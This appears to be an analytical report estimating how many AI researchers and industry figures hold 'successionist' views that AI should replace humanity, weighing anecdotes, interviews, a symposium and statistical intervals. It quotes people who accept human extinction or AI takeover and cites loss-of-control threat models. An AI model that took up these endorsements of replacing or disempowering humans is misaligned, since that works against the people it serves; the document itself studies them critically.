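# How common is the view among AI insiders that AI should replace humanity?

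## What counts as a successionist view, and who counts as an AI insider?

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity as the dominant or only intelligent life. The idea is older than the name. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025), an essay on why such beliefs spread, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought of future machines as our "mind children". The name comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who wanted a word for an attitude he had met among colleagues (*My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, 2024). The general press had taken up the subject by 2026, when Sigal Samuel described a subculture of growing importance in the Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*.

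Some of the people who build AI think it should replace humanity. It is hard to say how many, partly because the answer depends on how "accepting replacement" and "AI insider" are defined. Accepting replacement can mean wanting it or merely not minding it, and an AI insider can be a doctoral student with one conference paper or the head of a company. Changing either definition can easily change the share by a factor of ten.

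### Four attitudes that sound alike

Endorsement, the strongest attitude, means believing that replacement would be good and that someone should bring it about. An invented endorser might say, "Our job is to build what comes after us and then get out of its way." Conditional acceptance means approving of replacement only if the AI meets some standard, such as being conscious or morally better than we are: "If they could feel, and were kinder than us, I would not object to their taking our place." Indifference means not minding who ends up in charge or who survives: "People or machines, it is all the same to me." Resignation means expecting replacement without approving of it: "It is going to happen, and I hate it."

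Endorsement, conditional acceptance and indifference all count as successionism, because each treats the outcome as at least acceptable. Resignation does not count, though it can sound similar in conversation. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a talk with someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity, and he could see no other option. Quoted alone, that would make him sound like a successionist. But he had begun by calling it "not my preferred outcome", and he went on to say that he most feared everyone dying, so he was ranking bad outcomes and counts as resigned. Teslo also overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, which is close to pure conditional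 acceptance.

People who accept succession conditionally can hold very different views, depending on the condition. One person may require only that the AI be cleverer than we are, while another may require that a much wiser humanity choose the change after long reflection, and so in practice oppose anything the industry is likely to build soon. Kulveit separates the claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable from the claim that the succession likely to happen, if nobody prevents it, is good. He complains that successionists defend the first claim and then act as if they had established the second. He thinks successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, but allows that some future version of humanity may want to hand over to AI. So even Kulveit might answer "perhaps" to a survey question that doesn't specify a date or a kind of AI.

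Other cases are borderline. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) claims that utilitarians at AI companies (people who judge acts by the total well-being they produce) might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. People can take a risk without finding the bad outcome acceptable, as drivers do when they risk a crash. But a utilitarian who thinks the happy AIs would make up for the loss of every human seems to accept extinction on the condition that such AIs follow, and to be gambling that they will. We would have to ask these utilitarians which position they hold.

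Short public remarks can be even harder to grade. Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, discusses a post in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. Musk did not say whether humans would still be around afterwards, though many readers took him to be endorsing replacement.

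### How the definition moves the count

Critch defines a successionist as someone who believes AI will amount to one or more new species, foresees that those species will lead to human extinction "during our lifetimes", and accepts that outcome. This excludes someone who would welcome human extinction but thinks capable AI is two hundred years away.

He then lists six attitudes that can lead there:

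- egoism or tribalism, where people who will die some day anyway put their own goals, or their group's, ahead of humanity;
- shortsightedness, a fixation on some near goal whatever comes after it;
- misanthropy, the feeling that humanity is harmful or evil and ought to go;
- sacrificial transhumanism, which treats humanity as a fair price for a future of enhanced or digital beings;
- sacrificial romanticism, where love for an AI partner makes one's own death, or everyone's, seem beautiful;
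- sacrificial "AI parentism", which casts AIs as humanity's children, for whom the parents make way.

The last four involve some judgement that replacement is good or at least worth the loss, but egoism and shortsightedness need not. Critch compares the egoist to tobacco companies that get rich by making people ill, and the shortsighted person to oil executives who do nothing about global warming. A tobacco executive can sell cigarettes without thinking lung cancer acceptable. If a developer who races ahead for the money, and dislikes the thought of extinction but not enough to stop, is a successionist, then "accepting" extinction means only "not letting it get in the way", and the number of successionists could be very large. Critch can reply that these are only routes to successionism, and that a person becomes a successionist on foreseeing the extinction and carrying on regardless. That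 keeps the definition consistent but makes successionists hard to count, because the careless developer and the accepting one differ in what they foresee.

Removing the words "during our lifetimes" from Critch's definition would bring in a different group of people. One reader, responding on the discussion forum LessWrong to *Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation of the same date, but very much wanted to go on living. Critch's definition excludes this reader, while a definition without a time limit would include them as a clear case of indifference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes successionists who explicitly reject harm to humans yet remain open to a digital species taking humanity's place, so opposing violence doesn't settle whether someone is a successionist.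 Some philosophers use "humanity" for any intelligent life that began on Earth, including machines, so two people who both say they oppose human extinction can disagree about whether it has happened.

Counting people who want to merge with machines widens the category further. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the usual definition covers only AIs built from scratch that displace us. Torres quotes Samuel's wording, which describes people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if that meant our extinction. Torres says many more people in Silicon Valley want to become the successors themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds to computers. Torres grants that someone could want these "posthumans" to live alongside ordinary people, and calls this the coexistence view, in contrast to the replacement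 view. But Torres thinks coexistence is wholly implausible, because beings in charge of the world would have no use for us and we would take up resources.

Classifications of the same person can differ widely. Torres calls Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic "pro-extinctionists", though not AI successionists. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) places both men under the "replacement doctrine", which predicts that AI will take over some or most of the tasks people now do, while states, the economy and the human species carry on, with humans taking part at least as consumers or owners of capital. This doctrine does not endorse AI replacing humanity, so a keyword search for "replacement" would be a misleading way to find successionists. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die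 out, and bases the label on an argument about where his hopes would lead. That argument may be right, but a count based on it would reflect Torres's theory as much as insiders' own opinions.

In a "handover", humans survive but AI decides where civilisation goes. Teslo treats this as a separate position and found it much the more common of the two. Some people in the industry oppose it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a news report of November 2026, quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, saying that "we should not be okay" with it. *Alignment and succession* defines "control successionism" as the view that humans should not steer the future, and "experiential successionism" as the view that a universe where only AIs have experiences would have moral worth and could be better than a human one. Handover is a form of control successionism. The essay describes the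 mildest form, in which AI improves the machinery of government, as entirely reasonable, so a loosely worded question about AI making decisions would count people as successionists whom nobody would call that. Someone can also accept the experiential claim as philosophy without wanting such a universe.

A definition that refers to AI as the "dominant or only" intelligent life covers people who approve of a permanent handover to an AI ruler. But many of them care a good deal about human survival. A count should list them separately, or their numbers will obscure how many people would accept humans disappearing.

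A hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, whose views are all known exactly, illustrates the size of the effect. The first three rows of the table cover replacement within a lifetime, and each row adds people the rows above it left out.

| Who counts | People added | Running total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who want AI to replace humans and want to help it happen | 10 | 10 | 1% |
| Those who would accept it if the AI were conscious or morally better | 20 | 30 | 3% |
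| Those who do not mind either way | 20 | 50 | 5% |
| Those who would accept only a gradual, voluntary replacement over centuries | 40 | 90 | 9% |
| Those who want people to merge with machines until no biological humans remain | 60 | 150 | 15% |

The percentages differ from row to row only because the definitions do; the group's views stay the same. Critch's definition also requires foresight, which is separate from the distinctions between the rows. If only 25 of the first 50 people expect extinction in their lifetimes, his definition gives 2.5%. Suppose also that another 100 people are resigned. An interviewer who mistook their resignation for acceptance would report 25%, which would be wrong under even a generous definition.

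### Which insiders?

In this report, an AI insider is someone who does AI research or who works at, leads, or funds an AI developer. This definition includes people with very different reasons for being involved in AI.

Authors at machine-learning conferences are the easiest to find because their names are on the papers. They work all over the world, and many study problems unrelated to superintelligence. The staff of frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, have chosen employers whose stated aim is often to build AI that outperforms people. Founders and funders are few, so one person can shift the percentage by several points. In a group of 20, each person counts for 5%. AI safety researchers, who work on keeping AI from causing harm, overlap with all of these groups. A safety researcher who works at a frontier laboratory and publishes at these conferences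 belongs to three.

There are reasons to expect the shares to differ between groups, although they don't all point the same way. Kulveit argues that successionism relieves a tension felt by people who believe AI is dangerous and build it anyway, and that this tension grows with closeness to the work. If he is right, laboratory staff should hold the view more often than conference authors do. *Alignment and succession* attributes the view in part to the culture of San Francisco, which would raise the figure for companies based there. The same essay finds momentum towards succession in much of the discussion about AI alignment (making AI act on the goals people intend), so safety researchers may not be the group least likely to hold the view, even though they chose their careers to prevent disaster. These arguments are not measurements, but they are enough to rule out applying one group's percentage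 to another.

Pooling the groups would also give a misleading figure. If 1% of 18,000 conference authors and 10% of 2,000 laboratory staff held the view, with no overlap between the groups, the combined share would be 380 people in 20,000, or 1.9%. That is nearly double the share among conference authors and less than a fifth of the share among laboratory staff.

### Numbers and power

The prevalence of a view is the share of a defined group that holds it. To estimate it, pollsters draw respondents from a list called a sampling frame. If the list is last year's conference authors, it omits every engineer who has published nothing, and careful sampling from the list can't correct that omission.

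A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when the people heard from differ from the group they are supposed to represent. Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. The organiser told a dissenting speaker that he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". A poll of the attendees would therefore not have shown how common the view is among AI insiders in general.

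Social desirability bias is the tendency to hide views that others would condemn. Most people would condemn the wish to see humanity replaced, so an employer's questionnaire that asks for names will probably undercount successionists. At the symposium, attendees may well have felt pressure to appear successionist.

The prevalence of a view is also separate from the power of the people who hold it. If 20 of the 1,000 researchers in the earlier example decide what their companies build, and 4 of the 10 endorsers are among those 20, then endorsers make up 1% of the group but 20% of the people in charge. A speech by one of those 4 would be good evidence of what people in charge think, but almost no evidence of how common the view is in the whole group. Critch has a similar worry about power. He guesses that somewhere from 1% to 10% of AI developers accept succession, and he expects them to gain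 power as machines take over industries, partly because they can work together without saying which kind of successionist they are. Making AI obedient would not remove his worry, because obedient systems would serve successionist owners too. *Alignment and succession* also judges that successionists are still few but growing in influence, above all among those who shape AI development.

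## What have insiders reported about their colleagues?

Some AI researchers have publicly described views they heard from colleagues in informal conversation. Four such accounts come from prominent people: Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft; Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible; Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI; and Andrew Critch, who gave successionism its name. All four describe people in or around the industry who would accept or welcome AI replacing humanity. All four oppose the idea themselves, and only Critch gives a number for how common it is.

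### Lanier: a common topic with few believers

Lanier is a pioneer of virtual reality. According to UnHerd, he has worked at Microsoft since 2006 and has a second career as a critic of digital culture. He does not speak for Microsoft. He meets AI researchers at conferences and socially, and in 2025 he described their views on AI replacing humanity three times, in increasingly strong terms.

Jaron Lanier's first report was an aside in a New Yorker essay published on 22 March 2025, which his website lists as *Your A.I. Lover Will Change You*. He mentioned a "crazy" idea that he had been hearing at AI conferences, that people who have children become too committed to the human species. This idea isn't successionism, because someone could think that parents are biased towards humans and still want humans to survive.

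In April, Lanier said much more on Vox's podcast The Gray Area (*Will AI become God?*, 2025). The critic Émile Torres reports in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) that Lanier said he meets people working in AI who believe "it would be good to wipe out people" and that a future with AI would be better. According to Lanier, some of them do not want a "bio baby" because a child would attach them to the biological world when they should be committed to the AI of the future. Wanting to wipe people out plainly counts as endorsing replacement. Torres writes that Lanier meets "many" such people, but that word is outside the quotation marks, so it may be a paraphrase.

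In October 2025, Lanier told David Price, who was interviewing him for a Wall Street Journal essay, that such sentiments are staples of conversation among AI researchers at dinners, parties and anywhere else they gather (Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces the passage). He described a feeling among them that people who favour humans over AI carry a "reprehensible mind virus". But he also told Price that the number of people who hold the belief "is small", though they occupy positions of great influence.

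His two remarks are compatible, because a view can be a staple of conversation even if few people hold it. People may bring it up to argue about it or laugh at it. The remarks may also refer to beliefs of different strength. "Such sentiments" could include the complaint about parents, while the belief he says few people hold is that humans should make way for AI.

Someone who goes to enough parties will often encounter even a rare view. If 2% of AI researchers held this one and guests came at random, a table of ten would have an 18% chance of including at least one believer, and a party of sixty would have a 70% chance. Someone who sat down with ten new people twenty times a year would have a 98% chance of meeting at least one believer, and should expect to meet about four. Other guests repeating what believers had told them could easily make the topic seem to be everywhere. In reality, guests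 don't come at random. Believers probably seek each other out, so some parties would have many of them and others none.

"Small" also leaves the comparison group unclear. Fifty people would be a tiny share of the world's AI researchers but could be a large share of those who run and fund the leading companies.

Torres uses Lanier's Vox remarks and other evidence to reach a very different conclusion, that "pro-extinctionism" is not a fringe ideology but closer to the mainstream, because some of the most powerful people in Silicon Valley accept it. That argument is about power, so it could be sound even if very few people held the view. Torres also counts as pro-extinctionists people such as the investor Peter Thiel, who wants to transform the human body beyond recognition and keep living in it, whereas Lanier was talking about people who want humans out of the way. Torres and Lanier may therefore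 agree about the facts more than their words suggest. But if Torres means that a large share of AI researchers want AI to replace us, Lanier's later remark is evidence against that.

Lanier has an intellectual stake in the matter. He told The Gray Area that AI is a new and sometimes useful form of collaboration between people, not a new entity. He thinks technology makes sense only if it benefits somebody, and that people go wrong when they start treating the technology itself as the beneficiary. Successionists take this mistake (if it is one) to its extreme, so they make ideal opponents for him. He was describing them as early as 2014, when he sketched a figure in Edge's *The Myth Of AI* who says that a takeover by computers is "a good thing, because people had their chance". This kind of talk is probably more than a decade old, and Lanier is probably also quick to notice it.

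His interest in the subject could lead him to hear successionism in remarks that others would take as jokes. But saying that the believers are few makes his argument less alarming, so his interest gives him no reason to say it. I therefore trust "small" more than "staple", at least as a guide to how many people hold the view.

### Bengio: a fringe, of something

According to Futurism, Bengio told CNBC in 2024 that some people "might be happy to see humanity replaced by machines". He added that "it's a fringe, but these people can have a lot of power". Bengio heads an AI institute at the University of Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the methods behind current AI.

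Bengio gave no count, and he did not say which group these people are a fringe of. He could have meant AI researchers, the technology industry or the whole public. Futurism called them members of an elite tech fringe and described their attitude more strongly than he had, writing that they "want" AI to replace humans. Bengio's own words fit conditional acceptance at least as well as endorsement. He also did not say whether these people had told him their views themselves, as Lanier and Critch say the people they describe did.

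Bengio's remark was part of an argument for regulation. He told CNBC that AI systems cost billions of dollars to build, so very few organisations and countries will be able to build the most capable ones, and whoever controls those systems will gain economic, political and military power. He wants guardrails in place before that happens. If he is right, a handful of successionists in control of these systems would be enough to cause the harm he fears. He therefore has little reason to exaggerate their number, though he has some reason to exaggerate their power.

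Bengio had made a similar argument in a late 2023 interview, while discussing Google co-founder Larry Page's hopes for AI. He said he was afraid that "some human" would build superior machines that pursue what they want instead of what we want. He thought this should be a crime, as human cloning is. One such person is enough to justify a criminal law, so we can't infer from his support for one how common the attitude is.

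A 2023 blog post by Bengio is more informative about ordinary researchers. He wrote that colleagues who disagree with him about the risks of AI share humanist values. If he is right, most researchers who dismiss the danger do so because they expect AI to remain safe or controllable, and they should not be counted as successionists. But he was describing colleagues he argues with and may have been generous out of courtesy. A few of them may also include digital minds in the "humanity" they value.

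### Tegmark: one evening's argument

Tegmark's best-known testimony is about Page alone. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he describes hearing Page argue with Elon Musk at a party about the future of digital life. He calls Page's position "digital utopianism" and Page its most influential proponent. He does not estimate how many people in the industry agree with Page.

Torres later quotes Page as contending that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but the wording comes from Tegmark's summary of what Page argued at the party. A reader who comes across the quotation and the party story separately could easily take them for two pieces of evidence about Page, when both come from Tegmark's memory of one conversation.

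Tegmark at least heard it himself, but he is not a neutral observer. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from advanced AI, and Musk gave the institute $10 million in the year of the party. Even if every detail is right, the account is evidence only that one extremely powerful person defended a successionist-sounding position in 2015. That adds one person to a count of industry leaders but does not change any estimate of the share of researchers who hold the view.

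### Critch: more than 1%, maybe 10%

Critch wrote in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024) that he had met "a surprising number of people" who seemed to feel all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He estimated that more than 1% of AI developers feel this way, and "maybe as high as 10%", based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that "humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and should be replaced by AI".

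Critch asserts that the share is at least 1% but only allows that it could be as high as 10%, so quoting him as saying that 10% of AI developers are successionists overstates his view. He does not name a most likely value. The midpoint of the range is 5.5%, or about 3% if he was thinking in multiples, as people often do with rough guesses.

His 1–10% estimate also covers a broader attitude than the one his colleagues expressed to him. His evidence is mostly about colleagues who said that AI *should* replace us, but the estimate includes his egoists, who simply care more about something else and need not believe humanity should be replaced. Even if the estimate is right, the share of AI developers who endorse replacement could be well below it.

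Critch writes that he has met people who would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, and people who see AIs as children to make way for. He also believes he has seen romantic relationships with AI reinforce people's existing biases against humanity. He says least from experience about selfish and shortsighted successionists, who may be the largest groups, and offers only comparisons with tobacco and oil companies.

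He began working on the control of AI in 2012, did research in 2015 and 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and still spends a day or more each week on the problem through the University of California, Berkeley, and a philanthropic fund. That gives him good access to people in the San Francisco Bay Area and to safety researchers, but probably much less to engineers in Shenzhen or doctoral students in Munich. He does not say who counts as an "AI developer", or how he generalized from the colleagues he has talked to.

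#### The other 1–10%

The same post contains a second estimate with the same range, which is easy to confuse with the first. Critch expects 1–10% of all humans to gradually and willingly tolerate an economy that no longer serves people, until AI systems have replaced them too. This is a forecast, whereas the estimate for AI developers is about what they already think. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, far more than the entire AI industry.

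The forecast also can't serve as a check on the estimate, because both are based partly on the same conversations. Critch gives his meetings with colleagues as one reason for the forecast.

Successionists also help to justify his forecast and his business. He puts the chance that humanity will not survive the arrival of AI at about 85%. He attributes about 35 points of that to losing control of an early system, and the other 50 to a slower process in which machines take over one industry after another while a growing and increasingly powerful minority of people accept it. He thinks this second route would be much less likely without successionists. His proposed remedy is to strengthen industries that serve humans, above all healthcare, and he has co-founded a healthcare start-up. None of this shows that he inflated his tally of successionists. He says the meetings led him to the forecast,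 and he may well have started the company because he believed it. But nobody else has checked the tally.

### How much can hundreds of conversations tell us?

Suppose Critch had drawn 300 AI developers at random, and all of them had answered honestly. Chance alone would still make his result uncertain, and statisticians express that uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 samples out of 100. One standard method, due to Edwin Wilson, gives the ends of the interval as

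$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share found in the sample, *n* is the number of people asked, and *z* is 1.96. For 300 people it gives these results:

| Successionists among 300 | Share of the sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.3–2.9% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 4.4–10.1% |
| 30 | 10% | 7–14% |

None of these intervals covers Critch's full range of 1% to 10%, which is wider, in percentage points, than chance alone would produce in 300 random interviews. A random sample of just 60 people that included two successionists would give a similar interval, about 1–11%. So he seems to treat his hundreds of conversations as about as informative as a small random poll. That is sensible, because his colleagues are not a random sample and the formula doesn't account for how he met them.

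His wording suggests he made some allowance for this. Three people out of 300 would hardly be "many", so the share among the colleagues he spoke to was probably well above 1%. If it was 20 out of 300 (an invented figure), he must have had a reason to set his lower bound below that share. He may have suspected that successionists were more common among his acquaintances than among developers in general, or more willing than others to discuss the subject with him.

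With the same invented figure, if the true share among AI developers were 1%, successionists would have to be nearly seven times as common among his contacts as in the profession. That is easy to imagine, since he has spent years discussing human extinction in Berkeley. If the true share were 0.1%, they would have to be 67 times as common, which is much harder to believe. His conversations are therefore better evidence that successionists are not extremely rare than that they make up any particular share. If some colleagues hid the view from him, a tiny share is even less plausible.

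### Do the accounts support one another?

Lanier's "small" number and Bengio's "fringe" are consistent with Critch's 1–10%, but they do little to narrow that range, because both words could describe almost any share up to about a tenth.

The witnesses also know some of the same people. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and the healthcare start-up with Critch. Bengio signed the institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Three of the four therefore belong to overlapping groups of people worried about AI, and they may have heard about some of the same successionists, or even the same party.

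Lanier's account is the most useful check on the others. He works for a large technology company and rejects the idea that AI could be anybody's heir, because he doesn't think it is an entity. Yet he reports much the same thing from different dinners, that the believers are few and some of them hold important positions. Even by Critch's estimate, the only number any of them gives, at least nine in ten AI developers do not share the view.

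## What do interviews and reporting from inside the industry add?

Lanier, Bengio, Tegmark and Critch described conversations they happened to have had. Journalists seek out people to interview, and some ask everyone the same questions. We can therefore treat their reporting as a sample and check who took part, who chose them, and what question they were answering, as we would with a poll.

### An hour with a laboratory researcher

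Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer, reports on the beliefs of the people who build frontier AI. On a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded on 4 June 2026, she told the host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, that she had been having hour-long conversations with researchers from the frontier laboratories, always off the record. Some of the researchers were friends, and others were acquaintances or strangers.

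Sun asked the researchers what they thought AI would do to the world and how hopeful they felt. She also asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them said they had no idea what to suggest and that they expected few jobs to be left.

She then asked why they were building it anyway. The most common answer was that AI would be wonderful for people because it would cure diseases, make goods cheap and free everyone from demeaning work. Many also felt that someone would build superintelligence regardless, so they might as well help make it safer and earn a share of the proceeds. Neither answer is successionist, because researchers who hope for cures want AI to serve humans, and those who think the outcome is fixed sound resigned to it.

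Sun also says that it is not uncommon for laboratory researchers to think there is something like a 10% chance of AI killing everybody. Those reasons they gave Sun don't support the idea that they are indifferent to human extinction, which an outsider might infer from the fact that they keep working at the laboratories.

Sun has, however, met people who seem content to see AI in charge. She calls their views "successionist-lite" and gave two examples, without naming anyone. One man told her at a conference workshop that everybody there was worrying about what would happen to humans, but he was worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AIs were more deserving. The other man was talking with her on a walk about what people would do once machines did all the work. He said that perhaps we would all wear virtual-reality headsets and be happy,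 but have no power. When Sun asked whether we wanted that world, he replied that he was far more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in 1,000 years than in what happened to humans next year.

The man at the workshop endorsed a handover, since he wanted AIs to run governments and companies. The man on the walk sounds indifferent to who is in control. But neither of them, in the words Sun reports, said he would accept the disappearance of humans, and the headset-wearers are powerless but still alive. Both men count as successionists if the definition only requires AI to be the dominant form of intelligent life, but perhaps neither does if AI must be the only form.

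Sun heard both men's remarks in casual conversation, outside the hour-long interviews. She describes the men as influential in the AI world but does not say that either works at a laboratory, so their remarks are little evidence of what laboratory staff think. Her general impression is that the view that AI should replace humanity is not "the majority belief or common belief within the AI labs". She also calls such views "more niche" than the hopefulness and fatalism she usually hears.

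Sun's impression deserves some weight. People speak more freely off the record, which should reduce social desirability bias, and she finds the view worrying, so she has no obvious reason to play it down. But her friends are unlikely to be typical of laboratory researchers, and strangers who agree to an hour-long interview about the social effects of AI may care more about those effects than colleagues who decline. She also doesn't say how many researchers she interviewed. In *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026), she mentions more than 50 interviews for a New York Times essay on AI and work, but that figure includes economists and policy experts.

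Suppose she spoke to 20 laboratory researchers (an invented number), picked at random, and every successionist among them made the view plain. If 30% of laboratory researchers were successionists, the chance that she would meet at most one would be less than 1%. If 10% were, the chance would be 39%, and if 5% were, 74%. Meeting at most one in 20 interviews would therefore be good evidence that the view is not very common, but it could hardly distinguish 5% from 10%.

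Even that is generous, because none of the questions Sun described was about replacement. A researcher could easily talk for an hour about jobs, diseases and competition between companies without mentioning whether AI should replace humans. Her interviews are better evidence of why these researchers do their work than of what they would accept if asked.

#### Jokes and other replacements

Qureshi wondered whether people who say such things mean them or are "tech bros" posturing and being ironic. Sun thought the question was fair. She had been writing about another Silicon Valley idea, the "permanent underclass", into which everyone without a stake in AI will supposedly fall. She says most people who talk about it do not literally believe in it, but she takes the talk seriously because people act on it. She has spoken to many young workers who sought jobs at AI laboratories because they feared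 being trapped in that underclass, and a friend at Berkeley said about half of her doctoral cohort had decided to finish early to take such jobs.

That is a sensible way to tell a belief from a pose, but Sun reports nothing comparable for successionism. The man who talked about monkeys may have chosen his investments or research to fit that view, or he may have just enjoyed provoking a journalist. We would need to know what he does when acting on the view requires him to give something up.

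A listener can also mistake an ordinary remark for a successionist one. On a visit to China, Sun met teams from most of the country's important AI and robotics laboratories, and she writes that researchers there "spoke eagerly of building their replacements". They were talking about their jobs, since they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that could replace them as AI researchers. Someone can want to build such a system and still want humans to live well and remain in charge for ever. Sun also found that Chinese technology workers seemed less comfortable talking about social issues than she was used to, so if none of them raised human succession, that would be weak evidence that none of them thought about it.

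#### A different impression of the safety researchers

The online essay *why i am not a successionist* gives a very different impression from Sun's. It claims that a "large fraction" of the AI safety and alignment community endorses replacing humanity with a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI. It says many of them think such an AI could be better than our descendants, so we should choose it even if humans could instead survive and spread to other planets more slowly.

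This could be true even if Sun is right. She was speaking about people at the laboratories, while the essay is about safety researchers, many of whom work elsewhere. The attitudes also differ. Sun's two men were talking about the world that AI is likely to bring, while the essay describes people who would accept succession by an imagined AI if it had excellent values. Kulveit points out that this is different from approving of the succession we are likely to get.

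Still, the essay's "large fraction" is an impression, unsupported by any count. Its writer opposes successionism and may remember the discussions in which it came up better than the many in which it did not. Online discussion of the far future also attracts people who enjoy comparing total well-being across galaxies, and they are more likely than most to agree that AI should replace humanity.

### A larger set of interviews

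In principle, interviewers can easily avoid relying on friends and acquaintances by choosing people from a list. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 97 machine-learning researchers, most of whom Gates found through their papers at two leading conferences. This method is more systematic than interviewing people met socially, but researchers can still decline, and many conference authors have never worked at a frontier laboratory.

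The conversations were about the risks of advanced AI, a subject related to succession but distinct from it. A researcher can say that AI will remain controllable, or that it may wipe us out, without saying whether losing control or going extinct would be bad. Interviewers often assume that extinction would be a tragedy, as most people would.

An interview study of that size could have been quite informative about succession if everyone had been asked about it. With 97 people and no successionists, the formula given earlier for Critch's conversations yields a 95% interval of 0% to about 4%. With five successionists, the interval would be about 2% to 11%. Either result would narrow the range that Critch's guess leaves open, at least for conference authors in 2022.

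Counting the people who volunteer a successionist opinion is a poor way to measure how common the view is. Participants steer an open-ended interview, so the count is only a minimum. The views of those who never mentioned the subject are unknown, and it would be wrong to count them as opponents. If five of 97 people volunteered the view and ten others held it without saying so, the true number would be 15.

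### The symposium in New York

Sigal Samuel heard a researcher at an AI laboratory accept human extinction. Her Vox article of 28 May 2026 draws on the "Worthy Successor" symposium, an invitation-only event that AI market researcher Dan Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Samuel could attend only if she named no one she quoted except the keynote speakers. She reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape the American government's AI policy.

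Afterwards, about two dozen of those present went to a hotel balcony for drinks. A researcher from one of the major AI companies, sitting beside Samuel, told her that if humans did not survive, the human spirit would in some sense live on, because AI companies had trained their systems on human writing. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it."

His acceptance seems conditional, but the condition is easy to meet, because today's chatbots have all learned from human writing. In the words Samuel quotes, he did not ask that the AI be conscious, kind or happy. He would apparently accept human extinction in favour of almost any system the industry is likely to build, which makes him a much clearer case than either of the men Sun described.

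A biologist sitting opposite Samuel wanted people to merge with AI. He suggested asking AI how best to do it, then letting it direct its own evolution and ours. He said only a select group would make it through the change. Others in the party were transhumanists, who hope to preserve some improved version of humanity, or posthumanists, who want our descendants to move beyond humanity. Samuel notes that not all of them called themselves AI successionists, but she does not say how many belonged to each camp. The biologist may not be an AI insider.

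#### What attendance can show

Staff from three leading developers attended, so at least a few people at those companies found the subject worth their time, but they didn't necessarily agree with the organiser. People go to such events out of curiosity, to meet somebody, or to argue. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to tell the audience that AI should remain a tool, and Samuel went to write about the event. Attendance also doesn't show what an employer thinks, since companies don't choose how their researchers spend their evenings.

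A guest list can establish a minimum number of successionists, if we know what the guests think, but not a maximum. From Samuel's account, the minimum is one. If, for example, ten guests came from laboratories with 5,000 researchers between them, and all ten were successionists, they would make up 0.2% of those researchers. But if another 490 successionists worked at the same laboratories and weren't there because they had never heard of Faggella, the true share would be 10%.

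Audience reactions are no better a guide to how common the view is. Samuel reports loud applause after a talk in which Faggella argued that AI might carry the "flame" of consciousness further than humans can. Some listeners were no doubt applauding his conclusion, but others may have thought the talk was good or clapped because people around them did.

Samuel concludes that successionism "is not a fringe view", while Sun calls it niche. They may both be right, because Samuel seems to be describing the view's influence rather than how many people hold it. She writes in her next sentence that it is becoming highly influential, and goes on to describe its connections to investors and to the Trump administration.

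### Thirty-four conversations about a successor

The symposium's organiser, Faggella, also has a much longer record of asking people about succession. Faggella's podcast about what should come after humanity, *The Trajectory*, has a series on the idea of a "worthy successor". The series began in July 2024 with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and had reached its 34th episode by 25 September 2026, when Faggella released an interview with the philosopher David Pearce.

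If we treated the guests as a sample, we would want to know how many endorse replacement, would accept it on some condition, or reject it. The table sorts 26 of the 34 by the titles and descriptions of their episodes. This method is crude because Faggella often summarises a conversation of an hour or two in only a phrase.

| What the title or description suggests | Guests | Number |
|---|---|---|
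| Humans should make way, whatever the AI is like | None | 0 |
| Humans should make way if the AI meets a condition | Martin Rees | 1 |
| Humans, or their values, should keep a place | Nick Bostrom, Scott Aaronson, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Joe Carlsmith | 4 |
| Doubt about machine minds, or about the idea of a successor | Susan Schneider, Stephen Wolfram, Terrence Deacon, David Pearce | 4 |
| No clear position on replacement | Richard Sutton, Anders Sandberg, Jeff Hawkins, Joscha Bach, Peter Singer, Ed Boyden, Robin Hanson, Michael Johnson, David Sloan Wilson, Brian Thomas Swimme, John Smart, Francis Heylighen, Weaver Weinbaum, Luciano Floridi, Ben Goertzel, Henry Shevlin, David Dalrymple | 17 |

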